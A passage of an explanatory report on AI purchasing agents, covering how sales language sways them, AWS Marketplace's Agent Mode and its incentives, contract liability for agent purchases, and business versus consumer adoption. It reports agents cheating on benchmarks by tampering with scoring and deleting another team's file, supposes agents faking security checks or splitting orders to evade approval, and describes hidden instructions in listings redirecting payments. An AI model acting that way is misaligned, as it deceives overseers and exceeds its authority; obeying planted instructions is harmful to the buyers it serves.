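| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were less likely to choose advertised products and more likely to choose those with the store's own endorsement badge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a seller that gained the badge could have raised its price by 138% without losing sales. Wang found a similar response to advertising in newer models, with a "Sponsored" label lowering the share of agents that chose a heavily promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models. A store can therefore influence agents more through its own recommendations than through labelled advertisements.

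Praise in the seller's description raises a tool's share of agents' choices more than a label does. Wang added praise that no one could check, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". A description with four kinds of praise raised a tool's share by 43 points with GPT-5.4 mini and 44 with nano.

Praise sometimes led agents to choose tools that couldn't do the job. When a task involved a 300 MB file and one tool accepted files only up to 5 MB, GPT-5.4 nano picked that tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. Across all four tasks with a numerical limit, praise raised nano's failure rate from 16% to 51%. On the two of these tasks given to mini, praise raised its failure rate from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever picked a tool that lacked the right language or region.

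Larger models might do better than these small ones, but small models are cheap to run, which makes them attractive for the frequent, low-value purchases that companies are most likely to automate. Wang's best remedy was to list limits in separate data fields and remove the sales text. Nano then picked the capable tool 88% of the time, compared with 49% when the limits were in prose alongside the sales text. A company could do the same by giving its agent a table of prices and limits instead of the sellers' descriptions.

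Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much extra an agent will pay because of sales language. They showed models two equivalent products, added a sentence to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, an older model, adding "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. For Claude Sonnet, it offset an increase of 1.8%.

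If the 12.9% figure applied to a firm that spends $16,000 a month on paper, one sentence in a supplier's listing could cost the firm about $2,000 a month. A spending limit would be unlikely to catch this, because the increase is only about $5 on a $40 box.

Some models barely respond to price. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one 1% of the time, while Amazon's small Nova Micro model chose it 44% of the time. The study does not connect Nova Micro to Agent Mode, but a company that builds its own buying agent on AWS can choose Nova, and should first test whether the model picks the cheaper of two identical products.

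Outright manipulation was already less effective against the better models in 2025. Bansal and colleagues hid fake system instructions in restaurant descriptions, telling agents to choose that restaurant. These attacks often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ordinary praise may be the more lasting problem, because calling a product world-class isn't an attack that a security filter would block.

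### What Gray Swan's cheating tests add

An agent can understand a task and still cheat on it. The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* by Faisal (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

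InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

A buying agent could cheat by recording a security check it never made, or by splitting an order to stay below an approval threshold. A reviewer who sees only the finished request would struggle to spot either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns more generally that cheating by AI systems can mislead users when success is hard to verify.

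A company can't tell from the published cheating rates how often an agent will buy badly. Gray Swan's measure wouldn't count it as cheating if an agent picked the first product on the list or paid extra for a product because its description was flattering. The rates also come from scenarios designed to reveal cheating, which may offer more chances to take shortcuts than an order for toner. A company can reasonably use the rates to rule out a model that cheats in half its runs, but it shouldn't treat 0.8% as the expected share of bad purchases.

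### What AWS earns from a recommendation

AWS runs the Marketplace's catalogue, charges its sellers, and sells services that compete with some of their products. It also supplies Agent Mode, the agent that recommends those products to customers. For a login page, Agent Mode might recommend Okta, which competes with AWS's own sign-in service, Amazon Cognito. AWS earns a fee if the customer buys Okta through the Marketplace, and the whole price if the customer chooses Cognito.

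The fees may be a weak reason to favour one seller over another. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace Lowers Partner Fees In 'Game-Changer' Channel Move* that AWS cut its fee on privately negotiated consulting and other professional services from 2.5% to 0.5%. On a $100,000 contract, AWS now collects $500 instead of $2,500. The lower rate doesn't apply to software.

AWS can earn much more from customers' use of its cloud after a sale than from its fee on the sale. Jay Modh, who runs the AWS partner Intuitive.AI, told Haranas that lower fees would bring AWS more revenue from this "platform consumption". If a $100,000 project leads a customer to spend another $50,000 on AWS servers and storage, that revenue is a hundred times the fee. The bigger risk for buyers is therefore that AWS will favour products that run on its cloud over equally good ones that run elsewhere, rather than that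 it will promote whichever seller pays the highest fee.

An AI model can have such a preference without anyone intending it. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which models writing software favored particular cloud providers and sometimes replaced services in existing code without being asked. An agent that builds a website and buys the services it needs could commit a company to one cloud provider in the same way.

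An assistant can also influence people deliberately. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people shopped for eBooks, some of which the researchers had randomly chosen to sponsor. Assistants that promoted the sponsored books sold substantially more of them than prominent placement in search results did, according to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). The researchers also let people trade their book for $1 and found no significant sign that persuaded buyers valued their books less. Customer complaints might therefore never reveal this kind of steering.

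Even a neutral-sounding question can steer a buyer. If Agent Mode first asks whether the product should run in the buyer's AWS account, answering yes could rule out good products before anyone compares prices. These experiments show what AWS could do, but none of them tested Agent Mode, so they are not evidence of what AWS does.

### How a product gets onto Agent Mode's shortlist

AWS has named Agent Mode's sources, such as its own product records and live web pages, but neither Shao nor Haranas reported how much weight each source gets or whether sellers can pay for a better position. Buyers who see the comparison table can't tell why a product is missing from it.

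Sellers can influence most of this information. They write their own listings, and Albertson reported in July 2026 that AWS was offering them AI-assisted ones. In the 2025 mock store, having an AI model rewrite a product's description raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points. Buyers benefit if AWS's tool helps sellers state prices and limits clearly, but if it learns which phrases make agents more likely to choose a product, AWS would be helping sellers influence the agent it offers to buyers.

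A seller can also link its security documents to its listing, collect reviews and improve its own website. Consultants and other AWS partners can influence buyers through the "partner perspectives" that Agent Mode shows. A partner that earns money from installing a product has a reason to praise it, so a buyer should ask whether the partner sells or installs the product and, if so, give its opinion less weight.

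### Open to agents on the Marketplace, less so in the store

Amazon can reasonably argue that buyers can trust the Marketplace. AWS registers and reviews sellers, which protects an agent from some of the fraud it could encounter on the open web. Companies also set their own limits on what an agent may buy. If large customers found that AWS's agent gave them bad advice, AWS would risk losing their cloud business, which is worth far more than their spending on any one Marketplace product.

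AWS's best argument against concerns about favouritism is that buyers don't have to use its agent. An outside assistant such as Claude can search the catalogue and rank the results by the buyer's own criteria. Buyers can also give both agents the same request and compare the shortlists, which makes favouritism easier to detect. AWS still has some influence, because it supplies the search results and category rankings that the outside assistant receives.

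Amazon's retail store is less open to outside agents than AWS, which built a connector for outside assistants. Amazon went to court to keep Perplexity's shopping agents out of customers' accounts and won an injunction in March 2026. The injunction was an interim order, which a higher court can suspend, and it didn't settle who was right.

Security is one possible reason. An agent inside a customer's account can see past orders and spend money, and Amazon may have to deal with the complaints if the agent makes a mistake. On the Marketplace, the ready-made connector can't buy anything, and the routes that allow purchases require permission from the customer's administrator.

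The two businesses also earn money differently. AWS collects its fee whichever agent picked the software. The retail store also sells advertising, which would be less valuable if outside agents gave less weight to sponsored products, as the models in both experiments mostly did. With its own shopping assistant, Amazon can decide how to combine advertising and recommendations.

Amazon allows some uses of AI in its store. In September 2026 it released a plugin that lets sellers use AI to run their businesses there (Wheatley, 2026, *Amazon's new plugin lets sellers manage their entire e-commerce business with AI*). Amazon Business also accepts orders through its ordering interface, which is still the safer route for a company's own agent.

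### Whether an independent agent removes the conflict

A company could instead use an agent from a firm that doesn't run the store. Independent firms such as Coupa and Zip sell procurement software, and companies can also build an agent on a general AI model. Microsoft and Google run marketplaces for their own clouds. Each of these options has its own likely bias:

| Agent | How its owner earns money | What it can compare | Where its advice may lean |
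|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's Agent Mode | Seller fees and customers' use of AWS | Marketplace products, with information from the web | Products that run on AWS |
| A rival cloud marketplace's agent | Mostly the same, for its own cloud | Mainly its own catalogue | Products that run on that cloud |
| An independent procurement firm's agent | Subscriptions from buyers, and possibly payments from sellers | Any product it has data on | Sellers that pay the firm, or products it knows well |
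| A company's own agent | Nothing from the purchase, though the company pays for the AI model | Whatever the company connects it to | Brands and websites the model prefers |

Using a rival cloud provider's agent replaces one conflict of interest with a similar one, but comparing the two agents' recommendations can still serve as a check. If AWS's agent and Microsoft's both recommend the same sign-in service, the recommendation probably has little to do with either company's interests.

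An independent agent has two advantages. It can compare several stores, while each store sees only its own products and its own part of the customer's history. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues this but warns that collecting the whole history in one place creates new privacy risks. An independent agent can also follow the buyer's priorities, though imperfectly. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano chose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. It picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time, and 70% of the time when told to focus on price.

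A company that switches from Amazon's agent to an independent one could still get an agent biased towards Amazon, because the underlying AI model may have that bias. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. When results met the same requirements and appeared in the same position, every model favoured some websites over others. For shopping, 11 of the 12 leaned towards Amazon.

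The preference for certain websites was strong enough to override the request. When the agent chose only one of two items, and the one from a favoured site met one requirement fewer than the one from a disfavoured site, it chose the worse item about two thirds of the time. It almost never chose the worse item when the better one came from the favoured site.

Models also tend to recommend the same brands repeatedly. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each recommended their top brand or other entity in 70% to 76% of responses, averaged across topics. For laptops, two of the three recommended Dell most often and the other recommended Lenovo. The firms that develop these models also have commercial interests. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that the sources an assistant can use depend on its owner's licensing deals with publishers.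 An independent procurement firm that builds on such a model inherits these influences and may not know about them.

The choice of model can also affect the price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply negotiations. With Alibaba's Qwen models, buyers received between 52.7% and 91.4% of the gains from a deal, compared with between 44.3% and 53.9% with Google's Gemini models. Suppose a seller would accept $20,000 for a contract worth $30,000 to the buyer. A buyer who gets half the gain pays $25,000, and one who gets 90% pays $21,000. A company that lets an agent negotiate should test several models, because the most capable one may not get the best price.

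Using an agent from a firm independent of the store removes the store's direct interest in the sale, but the agent's choices still reflect its AI model's biases and may also serve another firm's interests. Before signing up, a company should ask the independent firm which AI model it uses and whether sellers pay it anything, including referral fees.

The company can then test whether names affect the agent's choice by giving it the same shortlist twice, once with the names of sellers and products and once with letters in their place. The test is based on the work of Song and colleagues, who found that hiding the names of websites weakened the models' preferences. If the choice changes, the name influenced it. That isn't always a mistake, because a vendor's name can lead the agent to consider a data breach that the shortlist leaves out. But the agent should then be able to give that reason,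 and a person can check whether it is true.

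## Who is bound and who pays when an agent buys wrongly

A company whose agent buys the wrong thing usually has to pay for it. In the United States, an order can bind a company even if none of its staff saw it, and AWS's terms leave most of the loss with the customer. The company may be able to cancel or claim against someone else, depending on what went wrong and how soon it notices.

### When software can make a contract

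American lawmakers answered the basic question of who is bound by a program's order long before today's AI agents existed. Under section 14 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comments apply this rule to a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain stock information.

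The drafters regarded such a program as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results. They also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition. A company can't escape a contract by arguing that no human intended that particular purchase, because the intention comes from setting up the program and using it.

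UETA is a model law, so it applies only in states that have adopted it. Illinois became the 49th to do so in June 2021, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021). New York is the only state without it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that UETA is also law in the District of Columbia.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies to interstate and foreign commerce, so it matters most in New York. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress didn't define when an action is legally attributable, so New York courts have to look to other law.

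The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted by the UN's trade law commission in 2024, has legal force only in countries that enact it. It attributes an automated action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attribution (UNCITRAL, 2025). The user can't avoid that attribution just because the result was unexpected.

All three texts establish that software can make a contract, but they mostly leave whether the buyer can get out of one to ordinary contract law.

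### Three ways a purchase can go wrong

#### The agent stays within its limits but buys badly

Suppose an agent has $3,000 to spend and buys a sign-in service that is too slow for the company's website. The contract binds the company, just as it would if an employee had chosen badly. The company has to pay unless the seller offers a way to cancel.

The company may have a claim against the seller if the listing was false. For example, it can disprove a claim that the service handles 10,000 logins an hour if the service handles only 1,000. "World-class" is usually too vague to sue over, although such praise can sway an agent. The agent should save a copy of the listing when it buys, because the seller can edit the page later.

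The company might also bring a claim against the firm that supplied the agent. UNCITRAL leaves such claims to other law, so the result depends largely on what that firm promised in its contract.

#### The agent exceeds its limits

A spending limit in a company's own settings rarely helps the company against a seller who never saw it. When a human employee overspends, agency law generally protects a seller who reasonably believed, based on the company's conduct, that the employee had authority. If courts treat an AI agent as a tool, the company's position may be even weaker, because it could not argue that the tool exceeded its authority.

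The company has a better argument if the seller should have noticed the error. Suppose an office orders ten boxes of paper every month. One month its agent confuses reams with boxes and orders 50 boxes. A supplier that has served the office for years might have reason to suspect a mistake, but a new supplier would not. Under American contract law, a buyer can sometimes undo a contract if the seller had reason to know of the buyer's mistake. UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule with a similar effect. Under that rule, the seller can't rely on an automated action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

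It is less clear whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority upheld the contracts after looking at what the programmer of B2C2's software had known. This test works for software that follows fixed rules, but the developer of an AI agent may not know what it will buy.

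Buyers and sellers can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing on a check in advance. The paper supplier could promise to query any order more than twice the usual size. If it then shipped the 50 boxes without asking, the company could probably undo the order under section 10 of UETA, which favours a party that followed an agreed security procedure over one that ignored it.

A company can also lose a right by automating a purchase. Under the same section, a person who mistypes an order on an automated site can undo it if the site gave no chance to correct the error. The person has to tell the seller promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The rule isn't limited to consumers, so it probably covers an employee. But the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws restricted it to human error, so it doesn't cover the same mistake by an AI agent. The loss is small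 in practice because most sites show a confirmation page, and the right doesn't apply to people there either.

#### An outsider deceives the agent

If the seller planted the false information or hidden instructions that misled the agent, the company can normally undo the contract for fraud and demand its money back. But it may be unable to collect if the agent paid through x402 and the company knows only the seller's wallet address.

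The case is harder if the seller is honest. Suppose a marketer who earns a commission on each sale hides instructions to AI agents in a product review, and the company's agent follows them and buys the product. A seller who didn't know about the instructions and has already delivered in good faith can usually enforce the contract, so the company would have to seek compensation from the marketer.

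An order that an agent was deceived into placing probably binds the company, because the agent is still the company's own tool. If a thief logs in as the company and places an order, that order may not bind the company under UETA, because the thief is not acting for it.

### AWS leaves the loss with the customer

AWS is stricter than UETA about stolen access. In its customer agreement of 1 June, AWS (2026) makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. AWS doesn't mention AI agents there, but "all activities" is broad enough to cover them. AWS also treats a customer as having taken any action that the customer permits a "person or entity" to take. It kept that wording in the version of 14 August, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. A customer could argue that a program is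 neither a person nor an entity, but the rule covering all account activity would still apply.

AWS (2026) deals with agents more directly in its service terms of 11 May. Customers using AgentCore payments must ensure that transactions are "accurate and authorized" and add suitable safeguards, such as human review. They are also "solely responsible" for transactions and disputes.

The May terms describe wallet payments in which AWS never handles the money. That description doesn't fit Marketplace purchases charged to the AWS bill, so a company should check which terms apply to those purchases before enabling them.

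For Marketplace purchases in general, AWS tells buyers to resolve disputes directly with the seller. It tells sellers that it isn't responsible for their transactions but may choose to help settle a dispute (AWS). If a seller sues AWS over something a customer's agent did, the customer may have to cover AWS's costs.

A customer can claim little from AWS itself. AWS supplies its services "as is", excludes lost profits, and caps its liability at what the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months. It promises to defend customers if the output of certain AI services infringes someone's intellectual property, but that promise doesn't cover buying the wrong software. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

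AWS can fairly leave the risk with customers who build an agent and choose its limits, since AWS can't know what they meant to buy. That argument is weaker when AWS's own Agent Mode misreads a request. Under the reasoning behind UETA, the party that could most easily have prevented an error should bear it, and here that might be AWS.

### Where consumers have stronger rights

US payment law gives consumers more protection than businesses, although the difference is smaller for credit cards than for bank accounts. The main federal rules come from the Truth in Lending Act and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

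| Problem | Consumer | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised credit card charge | Pays at most $50 | Also $50, but a firm with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to bear more |
| Unauthorised transfer from a bank account | Pays at most $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, and more if they wait | These federal limits don't apply; state law and the bank's contract decide |
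| Goods charged to a credit card but not delivered as agreed | Can dispute the charge under federal law | Usually depends on the card contract and the card network's rules |
| Change of mind after an online purchase | No general right to cancel | No general right to cancel |

A business can bear the whole loss from a fraudulent large electronic transfer if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. These rules may change. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a joint committee to study who should bear losses from fraudulent checks and wire transfers.

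The limits may not help consumers much when their own agent is at fault. They cover only unauthorised payments, and someone who gives an agent their card details has arguably authorised it to pay. A shopper who asks for one pair of shoes and receives three might have to rely on the store's return policy. A signed approval, as in AWS's consumer checkout, would at least show what the shopper had agreed to.

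Consumers in the EU can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, although they can lose this right for digital content once they agree to immediate access. Businesses have no equivalent general right. EU law also usually limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised payment to €50, while a business can agree to weaker protection in its contract with the bank.

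The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting terms that businesses could put in their own contracts (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). Neither text is law. Legislators generally protect consumers and expect businesses to negotiate, and the two projects follow that pattern.

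A business that buys through agents should therefore negotiate the protection it wants before the first order. In a private offer, it could ask the seller for 14 days to cancel anything an agent buys. Printing this condition on a purchase order instead is unreliable, since AWS, for one, refuses to be bound by terms that a customer adds to an order.

### A one-year licence instead of a one-month trial

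Suppose a company asks its agent for a one-month trial of a monitoring tool. At 5 p.m. on a Friday, the agent mistakenly accepts a public one-year offer for $12,000. A rule requiring approval for any commitment longer than a month would have stopped the purchase, but the company has none. AWS charges the full fee at once because the subscription is annual.

The contract binds the company under UETA. The seller received a valid acceptance and never saw the instruction to get a trial.

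The company has until 5 p.m. on Sunday to cancel without asking the seller. According to AWS's *Canceling product subscriptions*, buyers have 48 hours to cancel a public contract this way in the AWS console. If nobody checks the agent's purchases before Monday, the company misses the deadline. If the agent had bought through a private offer, the company would have had no such period.

Even if the company cancels on Saturday, it may still need to ask the seller for the $12,000 back. Cancelling stops future charges but doesn't automatically refund an invoice AWS has already issued.

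From Monday, the outcome depends mainly on the seller's goodwill and refund policy. The company has a reasonable chance, because sellers are familiar with such mistakes. Tackle's *Refund or cancel active AWS orders*, a help page for firms that sell on the Marketplace, lists accidental renewals and subscriptions to the wrong offer among the reasons for a refund or cancellation. If the seller agrees, it sends a cancellation request, which takes effect after seven days even if the company doesn't reply. This helps here, but a company could also lose a service it still needs if these requests go to an inbox nobody reads.

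If the seller refuses, the company could argue mistake. It would have a good case if its agent had asked the seller's sales assistant for a one-month trial and the assistant had sent a one-year offer, because the seller would have had reason to know that something was wrong. If the listing had described the annual plan as a trial, the company could also claim misrepresentation. Without such evidence, the seller would probably win.

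The company would recover little from AWS. If the agent ran on AgentCore and the company had paid $300 for that service over the previous year, AWS would owe at most $300, and only if the company proved that AWS was at fault. A contractor that built the agent might owe more if it had promised that the agent would check the contract length before accepting.

If a month's use is worth $1,000 to the company, the mistake costs it $11,000. A lawsuit could easily cost more than that, so the company would do better to offer the seller a compromise. If the seller kept three months' fees and refunded the rest, the company would get back $9,000.

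## Why business buying may move to agents sooner than consumer shopping

Some people in the industry expect companies to hand their buying to agents before shoppers do, even though companies have weaker legal protection when an agent buys the wrong thing. In June, House (2026) predicted in *Everyone is fighting over the wrong part of agentic commerce* that AI agents would transform procurement before consumer shopping. In September, the futurologist Magnus Lindkvist argued that agentic commerce (trade through AI agents) would hit business-to-business sales harder than retail, according to Business Leader's *Agentic commerce*. Lindkvist's claim is about the size of the effect rather than its timing, so either prediction could be right without the other.

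### What "sooner" could mean

Businesses can lead shoppers on one measure and trail them on another. In a hypothetical month, 100 companies place 10,000 orders worth $10 million, and 100,000 shoppers place 200,000 orders worth $20 million.

| Measure | Companies | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who use an agent | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30,000 of 100,000 (30%) |
| Orders that agents place | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 2,000 of 200,000 (1%) |
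| Money spent through those orders | $100,000 of $10 million (1%) | $400,000 of $20 million (2%) |
| Purchases completed without a person | 1,500 of 10,000 (15%) | 200 of 200,000 (0.1%) |

A larger share of shoppers than of companies use agents, and agents handle a larger share of shoppers' spending. But agents place a larger share of orders for companies, which also make far more purchases that no person approves. Companies' agents place many $50 orders, while people still sign the large contracts. Shoppers' agents place relatively few orders, but these average $200, twice what a shopper normally spends.

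Very small payments could distort the count of orders even more. An agent that buys 2,500 supplier records at two cents each makes 2,500 purchases and spends $50. If x402 payments become common, companies could soon account for most agent purchases by number while their agents still spend very little.

The last measure also depends on what counts as an agent. For decades, companies have used software that reorders stock by fixed rules, and counting it would already put them far ahead of consumers. This comparison covers only AI agents, which choose what to buy or when.

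### Five premises

Five premises could support the claim that businesses will move first. They come mostly from executives at AWS and one of its partners, who benefit if companies let agents buy more:

1. **Requirements, not taste, define much business buying.** Matt Yanchyshyn of AWS said buyers now describe what their software needs to do.
2. **Companies already delegate buying under written limits.** Yanchyshyn wants each company to decide which categories its agents may buy from alone.
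3. **Delay has a measurable cost.** Yanchyshyn told Shao that companies can't afford to wait months for security reviews, legal checks and budget approvals.
4. **Budgets, billing and audit are already in place.** AWS presents agents' purchases on the existing AWS bill as a way to use controls that finance teams already have.
5. **Small repeat purchases are numerous and tedious.** Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta expects agents to take over more of them.

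A premise supports the conclusion only if it is more true of companies than of shoppers. Several of the five premises also describe shoppers.

#### Requirements and taste

The argument that business buying may move to agents sooner assumes that consumers like choosing things for themselves. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director, as saying of shopping that "it's not really a problem to be solved". Few people would say the same of a business purchasing task such as comparing sign-in services.

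Agents respond strongly to stated requirements. *Welcome to the B2A Economy* (Moore and Moore, 2026) tested consumer agents in 11,307 runs covering physical goods and software. When asked for general graphic design software, the agents named Canva in 78% of runs and never named Adobe. When the user needed professional-level output, the agents picked Adobe every time.

The same thing happened with hairdryers. The agents chose a Shark over a more expensive Dyson in 91% of runs. When the user mentioned fine or colour-treated hair, they chose the Dyson 51% of the time, and when the user needed a dryer every day, they chose it 88% of the time. The study, by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, measured what the agents chose, not whether the choice was right. But it doesn't support a sharp distinction between business requirements and consumer taste, because consumers also have requirements,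 such as a dryer that suits fine hair.

Shoppers may be less likely than companies to state their requirements. Visa had 22 personal agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Some agents didn't ask whether the television had to work for gaming. That requirement is as definite as the number of users in a software order, but a company is more likely to have written down its requirements before anyone starts looking.

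The premise therefore holds for companies that write good requests. It is weaker for large contracts, where requirements can narrow the list of suppliers but price and terms depend on negotiation. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reported in July that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and that companies still had to work out how much authority to give them. An agent that negotiates well could do much of the work on a large contract while a person still signs it.

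#### Delegation under written limits

A company that gives an employee a purchasing card with a $500 limit has already decided how much of its money to trust someone else with. It can set the same limit for an agent, whereas most shoppers have never written a purchasing rule.

Shoppers may no longer need to write their own purchasing rules before letting an agent buy for them. In October 2026 Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which let customers register each outside agent separately in their Walmart account. Customers can choose to approve every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card, which many families have done.

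A company usually needs agreement from more people before it lets agents buy than a shopper does, who may decide alone or perhaps with a spouse. Security, legal, finance, procurement and the team that wants the product may all have a say. If each of the five had an 80% chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, all five would agree only 33% of the time. Departments influence each other, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

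One company decision can move thousands of orders to agents, while shoppers adopt agents one at a time. Companies may therefore start later but then move faster. This makes business buying more likely to lead consumer shopping in the share of orders placed through agents than in the share of buyers who use them.

#### The cost of waiting

A company can calculate what waiting costs. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour can't work for three hours because a tool needs approval, the delay costs $180.

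Letting an agent buy alone removes only the wait for approval. If a ten-week purchase includes two working days of waiting for the budget holder, it becomes 4% shorter. But when an engineer can choose a tool in ten minutes and then has to wait two days for permission to buy it, nearly all the delay disappears. Yanchyshyn's point about speed is much stronger for small tools that need no review than for the slow purchases that companies complain about most.

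Waiting can also cost some shoppers money, because a fare can rise or a sale can end. In early and mid-November, flights, travel and accommodation made up more than 40% of the agent spending that the payments company Stripe recorded, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026).

The biggest difference between business and consumer buying is who approves the purchase. Shoppers approve their own purchases and can do so on a phone in ten seconds. In a company, separation of duties means that the approver is usually someone other than the buyer, who may be in a meeting or on holiday. Removing the confirmation may therefore save a company two days, compared with ten seconds for a shopper. This is the best reason to expect autonomous purchases to spread faster in business, even if shoppers use agents just as much.

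#### Budgets, bills and records

Finance departments can already assign an agent's spending to a budget code, put it on a monthly bill and check it later. Until recently, shoppers had few good tools for limiting an agent.

The gap narrowed in autumn 2026. Wahba reported that OpenAI had introduced a Wallet, connected to American Express, Visa and Mastercard, that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. Walmart's profiles also list an agent's purchases separately from the customer's own. A spending limit, a card statement and a list of purchases may be enough for a household, which doesn't need invoice matching or departmental budgets.

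Companies also have a problem that most households don't, which is that the information an agent needs is often spread across several systems or not written down at all. Suppose an agent has permission to buy a $300 video editor, but the marketing team already has ten unused licences for it, listed in a spreadsheet the agent can't open. An experienced employee might know to ask marketing first. The agent would buy another licence, and the company would waste $300 even though the purchase was within budget and correctly billed and recorded.

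Some purchasing rules are unwritten habits. Staff may know that one supplier always delivers late, or that the finance director wants to hear about any new subscription in December. A company has to find these rules and write them down before an agent can follow them. That work could take longer than connecting the agent to AWS.

AWS seems to think companies' existing controls aren't enough. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026), it is betting that stronger safeguards and lower prices will persuade businesses to adopt AI agents.

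#### Small purchases, repeated often

Lindkvist said that agents would do for shopping what the washing machine did for laundry. Nobody would miss the work of reordering the same goods every week, but that applies as much to a household buying milk and washing powder as to a company buying gloves and printer paper, so the comparison doesn't explain why businesses might adopt agents sooner.

Many of a company's repeat purchases need only a fixed schedule or a reordering rule, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how many need an AI agent.

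An agent's mistakes also add up to more at a large company, because it places more orders. PYMNTS's *AWS Unveils AI Agent Marketplace as 'One-Stop Shop' for Enterprise Deployment* cites a July 2025 PYMNTS Intelligence report in which chief financial officers worried about "cascading payment errors." If an agent overpays by $5 per order, a company that places 4,000 orders a year loses $20,000 annually, while a household that orders weekly loses $260.

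However, the company can spend more on preventing the mistake. A $5,000 test of the agent adds $1.25 to the cost of each of the company's 4,000 orders, but would add $96 to each of the household's 52. Scale therefore helps companies that test their agents before connecting them to every office and hurts those that don't. Households have to rely on the firm that supplies the agent to test it.

### Consumer agents in November 2026

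Consumer agents have the advantage of reach, because a person can install an app in a minute without asking a security team. Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can shop for its users, in September 2026. By late October, people had downloaded it more than 10 million times, although it was available only in the United States and Canada.

Amazon and Walmart treat these agents in opposite ways. Amazon blocked Muse 12 days after its launch, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Amazon told the newspaper that apps that buy for customers should respect a store's decision about whether to take part. Walmart admits outside agents on its own terms, and in late November it said customers could use Muse to find Black Friday deals, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

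Both retailers also have their own agents. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can complete purchases automatically through its Auto-Buy feature. The number of active users nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2026, according to Amazon's figures in PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* (2026). Walmart wants its agent, Sparky, to turn a handwritten list into a full basket, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon and Walmart Bring AI Agents Closer to the Purchase* (2026).

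The retailers' results don't show how often these agents buy anything. Amazon said that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend over 40% more per order than those who don't, and Walmart reported 35% for Sparky. People planning a large order have more reason to ask for help, so the assistants may not have caused the extra spending. Wahba also cited a report by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion of additional sales in 2025. A sale can count as "supported" even if the assistant only answered a question and the customer did the buying.

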